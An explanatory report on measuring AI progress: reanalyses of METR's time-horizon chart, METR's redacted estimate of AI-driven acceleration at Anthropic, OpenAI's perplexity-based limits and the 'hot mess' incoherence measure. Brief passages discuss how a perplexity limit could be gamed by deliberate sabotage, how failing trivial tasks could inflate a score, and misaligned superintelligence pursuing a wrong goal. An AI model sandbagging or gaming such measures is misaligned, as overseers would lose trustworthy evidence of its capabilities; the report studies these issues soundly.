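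A common defence was that the trend would hold even if all the task times were too long, which is correct if they are too long by the same factor. Witkin replied that they probably are not, because expertise may save a larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose a horizon grows from 15 minutes to 4 hours, which is four doublings. If experts need the full 15 minutes for the short tasks but only one hour for the long ones, the horizon has doubled only twice, and the doubling time is twice as long as it appeared.

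Witkin was also right about the error bars. METR calculated them by resampling the tasks and the AI's attempts while holding the human times fixed, so they did not include uncertainty about those times.

His argument about leaked answers has held up less well. He matched METR's groups of tasks against a published list and estimated that almost two thirds of the tasks in the main set carried some risk of appearing in models' training data. Barry later reran the calculation without the public tasks, which by METR's count were about 15% of the suite. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5–10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of long machine-learning tasks on which the model had done extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The drop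 looks more like another case of a few tasks strongly affecting a result than like general contamination.

### New tasks, new numbers

METR revised its task suite in January 2026. According to its announcement, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks estimated to take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

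The update incidentally tested the metric's reliability, because METR measured some of the same models twice with overlapping sets of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The original confidence intervals covered most of these changes, so METR had described its uncertainty fairly well.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested the oldest models and reused the earlier figures for them. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024, from 109 to 89. These differences matter to forecasters because a doubling time of 131 days multiplies the horizon by about seven in a year, while 89 days multiplies it by about 17. One forum post, *METR Time Horizons* (2026), described the pace as tenfold a year and said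 it suggested artificial general intelligence within about three years, though its author expected the growth to slow.

### Four futures from the same data

The next reanalysis, the LessWrong post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), tested whether the data could support such forecasts. It applied item response theory, a method from educational testing. Because a pupil's percentage score depends partly on which questions came up, the method estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. The post treated AI models as the pupils and METR's tasks as the questions. Longer tasks were harder on average, but two tasks of the same length could differ in difficulty.

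The author then fitted four shapes to the growth of ability over time, and all four fit the past data about equally well. A straight line, meaning steady exponential growth, reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and an accelerating curve reached it in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, a threshold that some forecasters use for fully automated programming, the straight line gave July 2032 and the accelerating curve gave December 2029. A curve that levels off almost never reached one month. The estimated doubling time, 4.3 months, agreed with METR's, so the disagreement was only about future growth. Kwa replied that some of the shapes would probably fit badly if the author included models back to 2019. The author added them, and the results hardly changed.

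Commenters corrected a second claim. The post originally stated that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because METR had considered only tasks of typical difficulty. A model's chance of success on a typical task can indeed differ from its chance on a task picked at random. If a model succeeds 97% of the time on an easy one-hour task, 80% on an average one and 30% on a hard one, it has an 80% chance on the typical task but only 69% on one picked at random from the three. Kwa and Barry pointed out, however, that METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks, easy and hard, so its figure is closer to the one for a randomly picked task. The author agreed that the post had described METR's method incorrectly.

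Barry had been building a similar model, and its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, not ten times shorter. He suspected that the two models differed because they handled tasks with estimated human times differently. Experts' guesses are noisy, and a model that treats them as exact will greatly overestimate how much tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. The exchange was useful, and it depended on both people having built a model.

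### The regularisation mistake

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting software. The software was supposed to find the values of h and β that best explained the results, but it also subtracted a penalty that grew with β². Statisticians often add such penalties, a technique called regularisation, to stop a curve from following random noise. Here the penalty made all the curves slightly too flat, which tended to make weak models' 50% horizons too short and strong models' too long. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

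METR did not credit anyone with finding the mistake in its log of updates or in Barry's explanation, so it is unclear whether an employee or an outsider noticed it. The code was public, and at least one reader had run it in December, but this could not have exposed the mistake because the same code with the same penalty gives the same answer. Someone probably had to read the fitting step and ask why the penalty was there.

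Barry reasoned that one clear mistake might mean there were others, so he tried eleven other ways of estimating the success curve. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon of about 12 hours put it closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths. The reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

In one test, Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, because the model had occasionally failed very easy ones. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few real ones flatten it. There were no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the other end, so the flatter curve crossed 50% at a longer task length, which means a model could raise its headline score by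 failing a trivial task.

Noise in the human times also tended to inflate the horizons. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. When measurements are this noisy, the longest ones are likely to be overestimates. He simulated extra noise, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that the best models' horizons might be about 30% too long, though he could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

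Most of his changes lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, but the results generally stayed within METR's published intervals. He thought the biggest uncertainty was the choice of tasks, which often accounted for a factor of two in either direction.

### The 16-hour ceiling

In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who had recently joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already looked far too low. She did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and the benchmark was nearly saturated, with few hard tasks left.

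On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The model was the last point added to the original chart. METR had known since at least February that it needed much longer tasks (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026), but Kwa had described both building them and timing people on them as extremely expensive.

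### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The most thorough academic check came in October from two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026). In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve, which was shared by all the AI models and constrained so that longer tasks never became easier. They also fitted a second version based on item response theory, which let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

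In both versions, the difficulty of METR's tasks for an AI rose steadily with the time humans needed over most of the range, but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Growth from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked that the spline was not just fitting noise by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitting each model on four groups, and predicting the results on the fifth. The new versions predicted better than the strongest of METR's own methods on all 12 of their scoring measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models were outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals, whereas under each of Barry's changes the estimates for newer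 models had generally stayed inside them.

They also found a problem that a simple rerun would miss. METR's basic method treats repeated attempts at a task as independent. If they were, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all passes or all fails, but 83% were. An AI that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information than single attempts at eight separate tasks would.

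Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth, and one of their results indirectly supports METR's chart. When they plotted each model's estimated ability on a suitable scale, without converting it to hours, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of general ability on these tasks but a worse measure of time. Nguyen and Fithian also warned that the relationship between time and difficulty could bend again among the longer tasks METR was about to add.

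Their analysis assumes that the tasks are representative and that the human times mean the same thing throughout, so it does not answer Witkin. It also does not settle the objection about scales from the December comments. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argued more generally in August that no existing measure has units that always stand for the same amount of AI capability, as degrees do for heat. Without such units, "exponential" describes the measure and not necessarily the capability.

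### The November update and the human times

METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, with horizons still doubling about every 3.6 months. A working week is well past the old ceiling and above the 24 hours Cotra had expected by the end of the year.

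Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks address one of the oldest complaints about the chart, that it covers only work a program can mark. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the change but wanted much more of this work.

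Nine days later, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the part of Witkin's critique that nobody had fully examined. METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exact. ErnestScribbler accounted for the uncertainty in those times from the small number of attempts, the failures and the expert guesses, and carried it through to the horizons and the doubling time.

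Witkin had argued that confidence intervals for the human times would be enormous. Including the uncertainty in those times made the horizons' intervals only 14% wider. Counting failed attempts made the horizons 28–47% longer, whereas most of his concerns implied shorter ones. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. None of these changes moved the doubling time by more than 10%.

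ErnestScribbler could not test one remaining possible bias with public data and asked METR for more data. If METR gave harder tasks to better engineers, the times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate. Witkin described the same kind of uneven error, but in the opposite direction. Soon after publication, the post had 3 karma and no comments, which is almost no attention for a useful check on one of the best-known charts in AI.

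No check so far has overturned the growth trend, at least for self-contained software tasks. Estimates of individual models' horizons are much less robust. For Opus 4.6, Barry's methods gave anything from just over five hours to about 12, depending on how he handled noise and whether he kept the public tasks, and he thought all of them defensible. The recent doubling time is more robust than individual horizons but less robust than the overall trend. It has stayed near four months under most methods, but it changed by a fifth when METR changed the tasks.

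This agreement is limited evidence because nearly all the checks were reanalyses of METR's own tasks. If those tasks resemble what AI companies train their models to do, as shash42 suspected, every method will show the same fast growth. The closest thing to a replication is METR's follow-up work in other fields, which found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. The agreement would be more convincing if another group had built its own tasks and timed its own engineers.

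### How people used the chart

The chart spread much faster than the criticism. Within weeks of its release, it was all over social media and had reached the *Financial Times*, as the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus noted in an early objection (*The latest AI scaling graph*). Nguyen and Fithian report that the *New York Times* later compared it to Moore's law, the long-running observation about the growth of computing power, and that it helped inspire calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* said the mood had gone from feverish to panicked after one update.

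According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists took METR's time horizon chart as evidence that human-level AI was close, people worried about safety took it as evidence of approaching catastrophe, and chief executives changed their strategies because AI might eventually replace whole departments. METR had not measured any of these things. Some forecasters used the chart more carefully, but their results still depended heavily on guesses. Kwa noted that changing one uncertain parameter in a well-known forecast could move the arrival of fully automated programming from 2028 to 2050.

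METR was partly responsible for misreadings of its measure. Its summary described the measure as the length of tasks that AI agents "can complete", which suggests far more than a 50% success rate on self-contained problems. Witkin called such phrasing misleading, which was a partly fair criticism. He also objected to METR's prediction that within a decade agents would complete a large share of software tasks that take people days or weeks. Later evidence has so far supported METR on that point, since the time horizon in its own tests reached a working week in under two years.

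METR's staff spent much of 2026 correcting misunderstandings. David Rein, who co-wrote the preprint, explained the figures at length in an AXRP interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). His colleague Sydney Von Arx told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph", and Thompson repeated the remark in his own explanation of myths about the chart. METR also added questions and answers to its results page, explaining that a two-hour horizon is not the time an AI can work alone and that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do every job. Below these, METR keeps a dated log of additions and corrections, which includes the regularisation mistake.

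This is better practice than most benchmarks follow, but it reached fewer people than the chart did. The Mythos result appeared in May, in the same update as the warning about 16 hours, and the reaction was strong enough that Marcus wrote a rebuttal, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

More recent arguments concern AI performance outside the test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work. At 80% success, the projections were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' figures. But Naam had estimated the horizons from another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the comparison tests an extrapolation of METR's chart rather than METR's own measurements. METR examined the separate question of how much AI speeds up actual research in *Independent Assessment of AI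 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

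## Capability measures built on company data outsiders cannot see

Outsiders could check METR's time horizon closely because METR had posted its code and results. In November 2026, two other accounts of AI progress drew on data that only a company held. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on AI development, with a measure that OpenAI computes from its private code.

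### One scale for many benchmarks

METR's estimate depends on an index of general capability. A single benchmark is no use for following progress over many years, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve, like the one METR fits for its time horizons:

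score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a hard one a difficulty of 3, both with α = 2. A model with a capability of 2.5 should score 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If another model was run only on the hard benchmark and also scored 27%, the method places it at 2.5 too. The method can therefore compare models that were never run on the same benchmark, provided enough other models' scores link the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

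The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. METR wanted to know the ratio between two rates of growth, which does not depend on the choice of anchors.

The index predicts METR's time horizons well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect), which gives it some convergent validity. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model. Claude models, for example, beat the method's prediction on a coding benchmark and fell short of it on one that involves images. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would also double its weight without changing the questions.

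They also ran a null control to test how often their method would report a sudden speed-up that wasn't there. On artificial data in which progress was perfectly steady, it reported one 38% of the time on average and 54% of the time under the worst conditions. They recommended treating a detected speed-up as a reason to look for other evidence.

### The estimate for Anthropic

Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), called AECI. It covers about 300 models and uses mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with public ECI scores, according to a set of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The test for acceleration divides the rate at which the best score rises after a given date by the rate before it. If the best score rose by 15 points a year before the date and 29 points a year after, progress sped up by a factor of about 1.9.

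The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results, which include an estimate that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

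Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. This range is more worrying than the confidence interval, because 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or because Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. Overall, METR judged the factor to be about two on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

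METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and said other factors had probably contributed to the original speed-up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR had cited no decisive evidence for AI's role.

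### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed information. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence behind them.

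METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is useful because it keeps readers from mistaking the published evidence for the whole case, but they still cannot weigh what is missing. METR wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information. The redactions removed, among other things, METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. One Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation appears only as a redacted "non-AI factor", so readers know that a rival explanation exists but not what it is.

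Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter either. METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### From a factor of two to a factor of ten

In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Soon after METR's report, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

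Cotra then estimated how much AI must be speeding up researchers. She treated a model's capability as training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four while compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, so it has to improve three times as fast as before. She put this factor at about 2.5 to 3, then widened the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it was due to AI.

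Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter about equally, which makes software progress proportional to the square root of labour. Making progress 2 to 3 times faster would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raised this to roughly 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, but this is weak support because METR's own research has found that people are bad at estimating such speed-ups.

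Each step magnifies any error in the starting figure. If the example used METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of 2, total growth would be 2.8 units, and software would supply 1.8 of them. Squaring 1.8 gives about 3, whereas starting from 2 gives a final result of 9. Both starting figures come from the same report.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, said the result had not surprised him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the scores of public models alone could also fit another explanation, that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. In his view, the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models ruled that out. Those scores also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. He accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report, but wanted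 Congress to subpoena the redacted material.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, drew a more limited conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He thought the report was strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power. A doubling had occurred without faster growth in compute, which counts against the view that compute strictly limits progress, but compute could still become the limit later. He also pointed out that anyone who doubts AI's role must explain the speed-up another way, such as by supposing that research had become more productive for a given effort.

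### Did the speed-up simply reach Anthropic late?

The most serious challenge to METR's attribution used public data. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observed that the best ECI scores had already started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and puts it at 90%, nearly as large as the one METR found at Anthropic.

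When nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately, the 2024 change appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which sped up only in late 2025. Each company had doubled its pace once. METR may therefore have measured the benefit of reinforcement learning arriving late at Anthropic. Nobody had credited coding agents with the speed-up at OpenAI, because in 2024 the agents were not good enough to help much.

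METR accepted that other factors had probably helped start the acceleration, and it credited AI mainly with sustaining the fast pace. But according to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's progress also sped up and then stayed roughly linear at the higher rate. If a one-off change in training can raise the pace for that long, Anthropic's continued fast pace is little evidence of how much AI contributed. Public scores can't identify the cause of a change in pace, though they can date it. METR may have had a good answer in the redacted material.

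A LessWrong user argued in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI should be seeing a speed-up similar to Anthropic's, since OpenAI's models are nearly as good. A report from OpenAI showed its researchers' use of AI tools rising by about 900% since July and lines of code per person rising about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This comparison is suggestive but rough, because a company short of computing power might run the same number of experiments but choose them better.

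### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems may become. They suggested a measure from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist had published eight days earlier. Pachocki argued that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that companies should track how well their models do this.

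A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pre-training, it learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. To score it, researchers run it on text that was not in its training data and note the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the loss is (0.693 + 1.386 + 0.693) / 3 = 0.924, and the perplexity is about 2.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

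Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposed that companies agree not to pass a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

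The quantity is precise, but there is only a rough rule for interpreting it. Pachocki did not know which capabilities would appear in the next window. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which ones would appear at each earlier loss either. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be based on extrapolating from a few past models.

### The same prediction, two scores

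Comparing perplexity across companies is even harder, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models give a short passage a total probability of 1/16, so they predict it equally well. One company's software splits the passage into four tokens and the other's splits it into eight. The first model's perplexity is 16^(1/4) = 2, while the second's is 16^(1/8), or about 1.41. The second model's lower perplexity makes it look better, but only because the same uncertainty is spread over more tokens.

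The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) pointed out a practical problem within hours of the proposal. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a shared limit on perplexity per token would stop Anthropic first. Three defenders of the proposal replied that it was not yet specific and that adjusting for the difference in tokens would be easy. They were right that the adjustment is easy, since it only requires dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Both models in the example would then get the same score.

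OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits the text, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), relays a concern that the figures in OpenAI's own chart may not correct for this change. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this, but OpenAI acknowledged that its held-out code set was small.

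### Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain why the measure was poor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, did both on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He released the company's loss curve, praised OpenAI's openness and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

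He objected to using it as a limit mainly because it leaves out everything a model learns afterwards. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. The 15.5-point difference came entirely from later training, and equals roughly six months of progress at METR's recent trend of about 29 points a year.

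A limit on loss alone would therefore encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. He also thought loss was easy to game. Zach Stein-Perlman had similarly suggested in the comments on Davidmanheim's post that a company could raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the company cares about. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures would be even easier to game, but agreed that a company could do this by deliberately sabotaging the result on a known dataset.

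The two companies' curves cannot be compared on one chart because each company used its own code, and one company's code may be more repetitive and so easier to predict. Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Outsiders trying to infer Anthropic's inputs had evidently been making a consistent error, which they could not have found by checking one another's calculations.

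Pachocki has not dropped the idea. In an interview published on 7 December, he said that the industry "must establish a stopping point".

### What outsiders could check, and what METR found inside

The 13 losses OpenAI published were enough for Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) to reanalyse them within two days, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines and found that the loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the same data as confirmation that pre-training was still improving.

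The direction of the change is clearer than its size. The earlier decline was so slow that a small error in measuring it greatly changes the ratio. If the change of tokenizer had hidden half of the earlier improvement, the true earlier rate would have been 0.044 a year, and the acceleration would be about 3.5-fold instead of sevenfold. Only OpenAI can test this, by scoring the old models again.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user had Claude redraw METR's graph of AECI scores in several ways. One version showed a one-time jump for Mythos followed by a new trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the new trend began ten weeks later. The user still thought METR was probably right about the current pace, but suggested that progress for much of 2026 had been closer to 1.5 times the old rate. The error bars were wide enough that the whole pattern could be noise.

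Outsiders could not recompute any point in either case because, although the formulas are public, Anthropic's internal benchmarks and OpenAI's code are not. METR did publish a confidence interval and the results of alternative analyses, so readers without access to the data could still see that the estimate was fragile. Readers can also partly check the acceleration Anthropic reported against public ECI scores, but there is no comparable public record of perplexity for closed models.

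People with access to company data have found errors that outsiders could not. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but did not agree that its evidence was adequate.

The public version of the next risk report, in August, stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that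 catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Because the public wording was technically accurate, readers could not have detected the difference by checking the arithmetic in the published text.

Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators within AI companies, which neither OpenAI essay mentions. The benefit would depend on what the evaluators could publish. METR had eleven weeks of access but still could not show readers why it attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

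## Measuring incoherence as a share of error

In February 2026, Anthropic's fellowship programme produced a measure of AI "incoherence". Unlike Anthropic's index and OpenAI's perplexity figures, it was open to outside checks, because its authors released their code and data. Most of the argument was over what "incoherence" means. The idea began as an informal survey three years earlier.

### The 2023 survey

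A common argument about AI risk is that a superintelligent AI with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it relentlessly, with disastrous results for people. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google Brain, replied that this argument assumes very intelligent systems will also be very coherent, meaning their behaviour consistently serves one goal. Humans are apparently the most intelligent animals, yet they constantly undermine their own plans. He proposed that entities tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent.

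To test this, he recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people, including one of those four, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The instructions described coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed goal explains the entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a self-undermining "hot mess". No participant knew the hypothesis or ranked both qualities.

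Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters also judged AI models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and listed its weaknesses. It had few raters, and they had similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they interpreted the question differently. An intelligent entity might also seem incoherent only because observers can't follow its plans. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand fewer of a crow's actions.

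He also accepted that an entity could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. He treated effectiveness as roughly total capability multiplied by the share of it that the entity applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 80% to 30%, effectiveness still rises from 8 to 30.

Critics pressed this point hardest, and their objections would hold even if the survey had been perfect. In the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the writer gwern observed that people kill amoebas all the time with soap and bleach, and that being more coherent than people does not help the amoebas. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly argued that the US Congress, which the raters had placed among the least coherent organisations, would still pursue power and resources effectively if it could achieve almost anything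 it wanted.

Other commenters doubted the result itself. The organisations on the list were well known, and an organisation can become well known by being either intelligent or coherent. Within such a group, the two qualities can be negatively correlated even if they are unrelated among organisations in general. Raters may also have confused coherence with simplicity. A thermostat, for example, is simple but will go on heating a room with the window open.

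### From a ranking to a ratio

Sohl-Dickstein had suggested replacing the rankings with a more objective measure, such as how much an AI model's performance changes when only the random seed changes. In a footnote, he restated his hypothesis in terms of bias and variance, two standard components of error in statistics. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) developed that version into a measure in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was one of the paper's five authors.

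The procedure is to give a model the same question many times. Its answers vary because it chooses its words partly at random. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around their average. Then:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

A model's incoherence is 0 if it makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average, so that all of its error comes from scatter.

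Because the measure is a ratio, it can rise when a model gets better. Suppose Model A has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01, so its total error is 0.10 and its incoherence is 10%. Model B has the same variance but a squared bias of 0.01, so its total error is 0.02 and its incoherence is 50%. Model B has one-fifth of Model A's error and its answers are no more scattered, but its incoherence is five times as high.

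The ratio is easier to interpret for a test that a model either passes or fails. If the model passes with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is 1 − p. Dividing the variance by the error leaves p, so incoherence on a single test is just the pass rate, and a model that passes 90% of the time counts as more incoherent than one that passes 10% of the time. Adding up the variance and the error over many tests before dividing gives the chance that a model that has just failed a test would pass it on another try, which is useful to know but which few people would call incoherence.

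### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), broader exam questions (MMLU), 500 real software problems (SWE-Bench) and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. The team usually collected 30 answers to each question, after checking on one model that the estimates stabilized at about that number.

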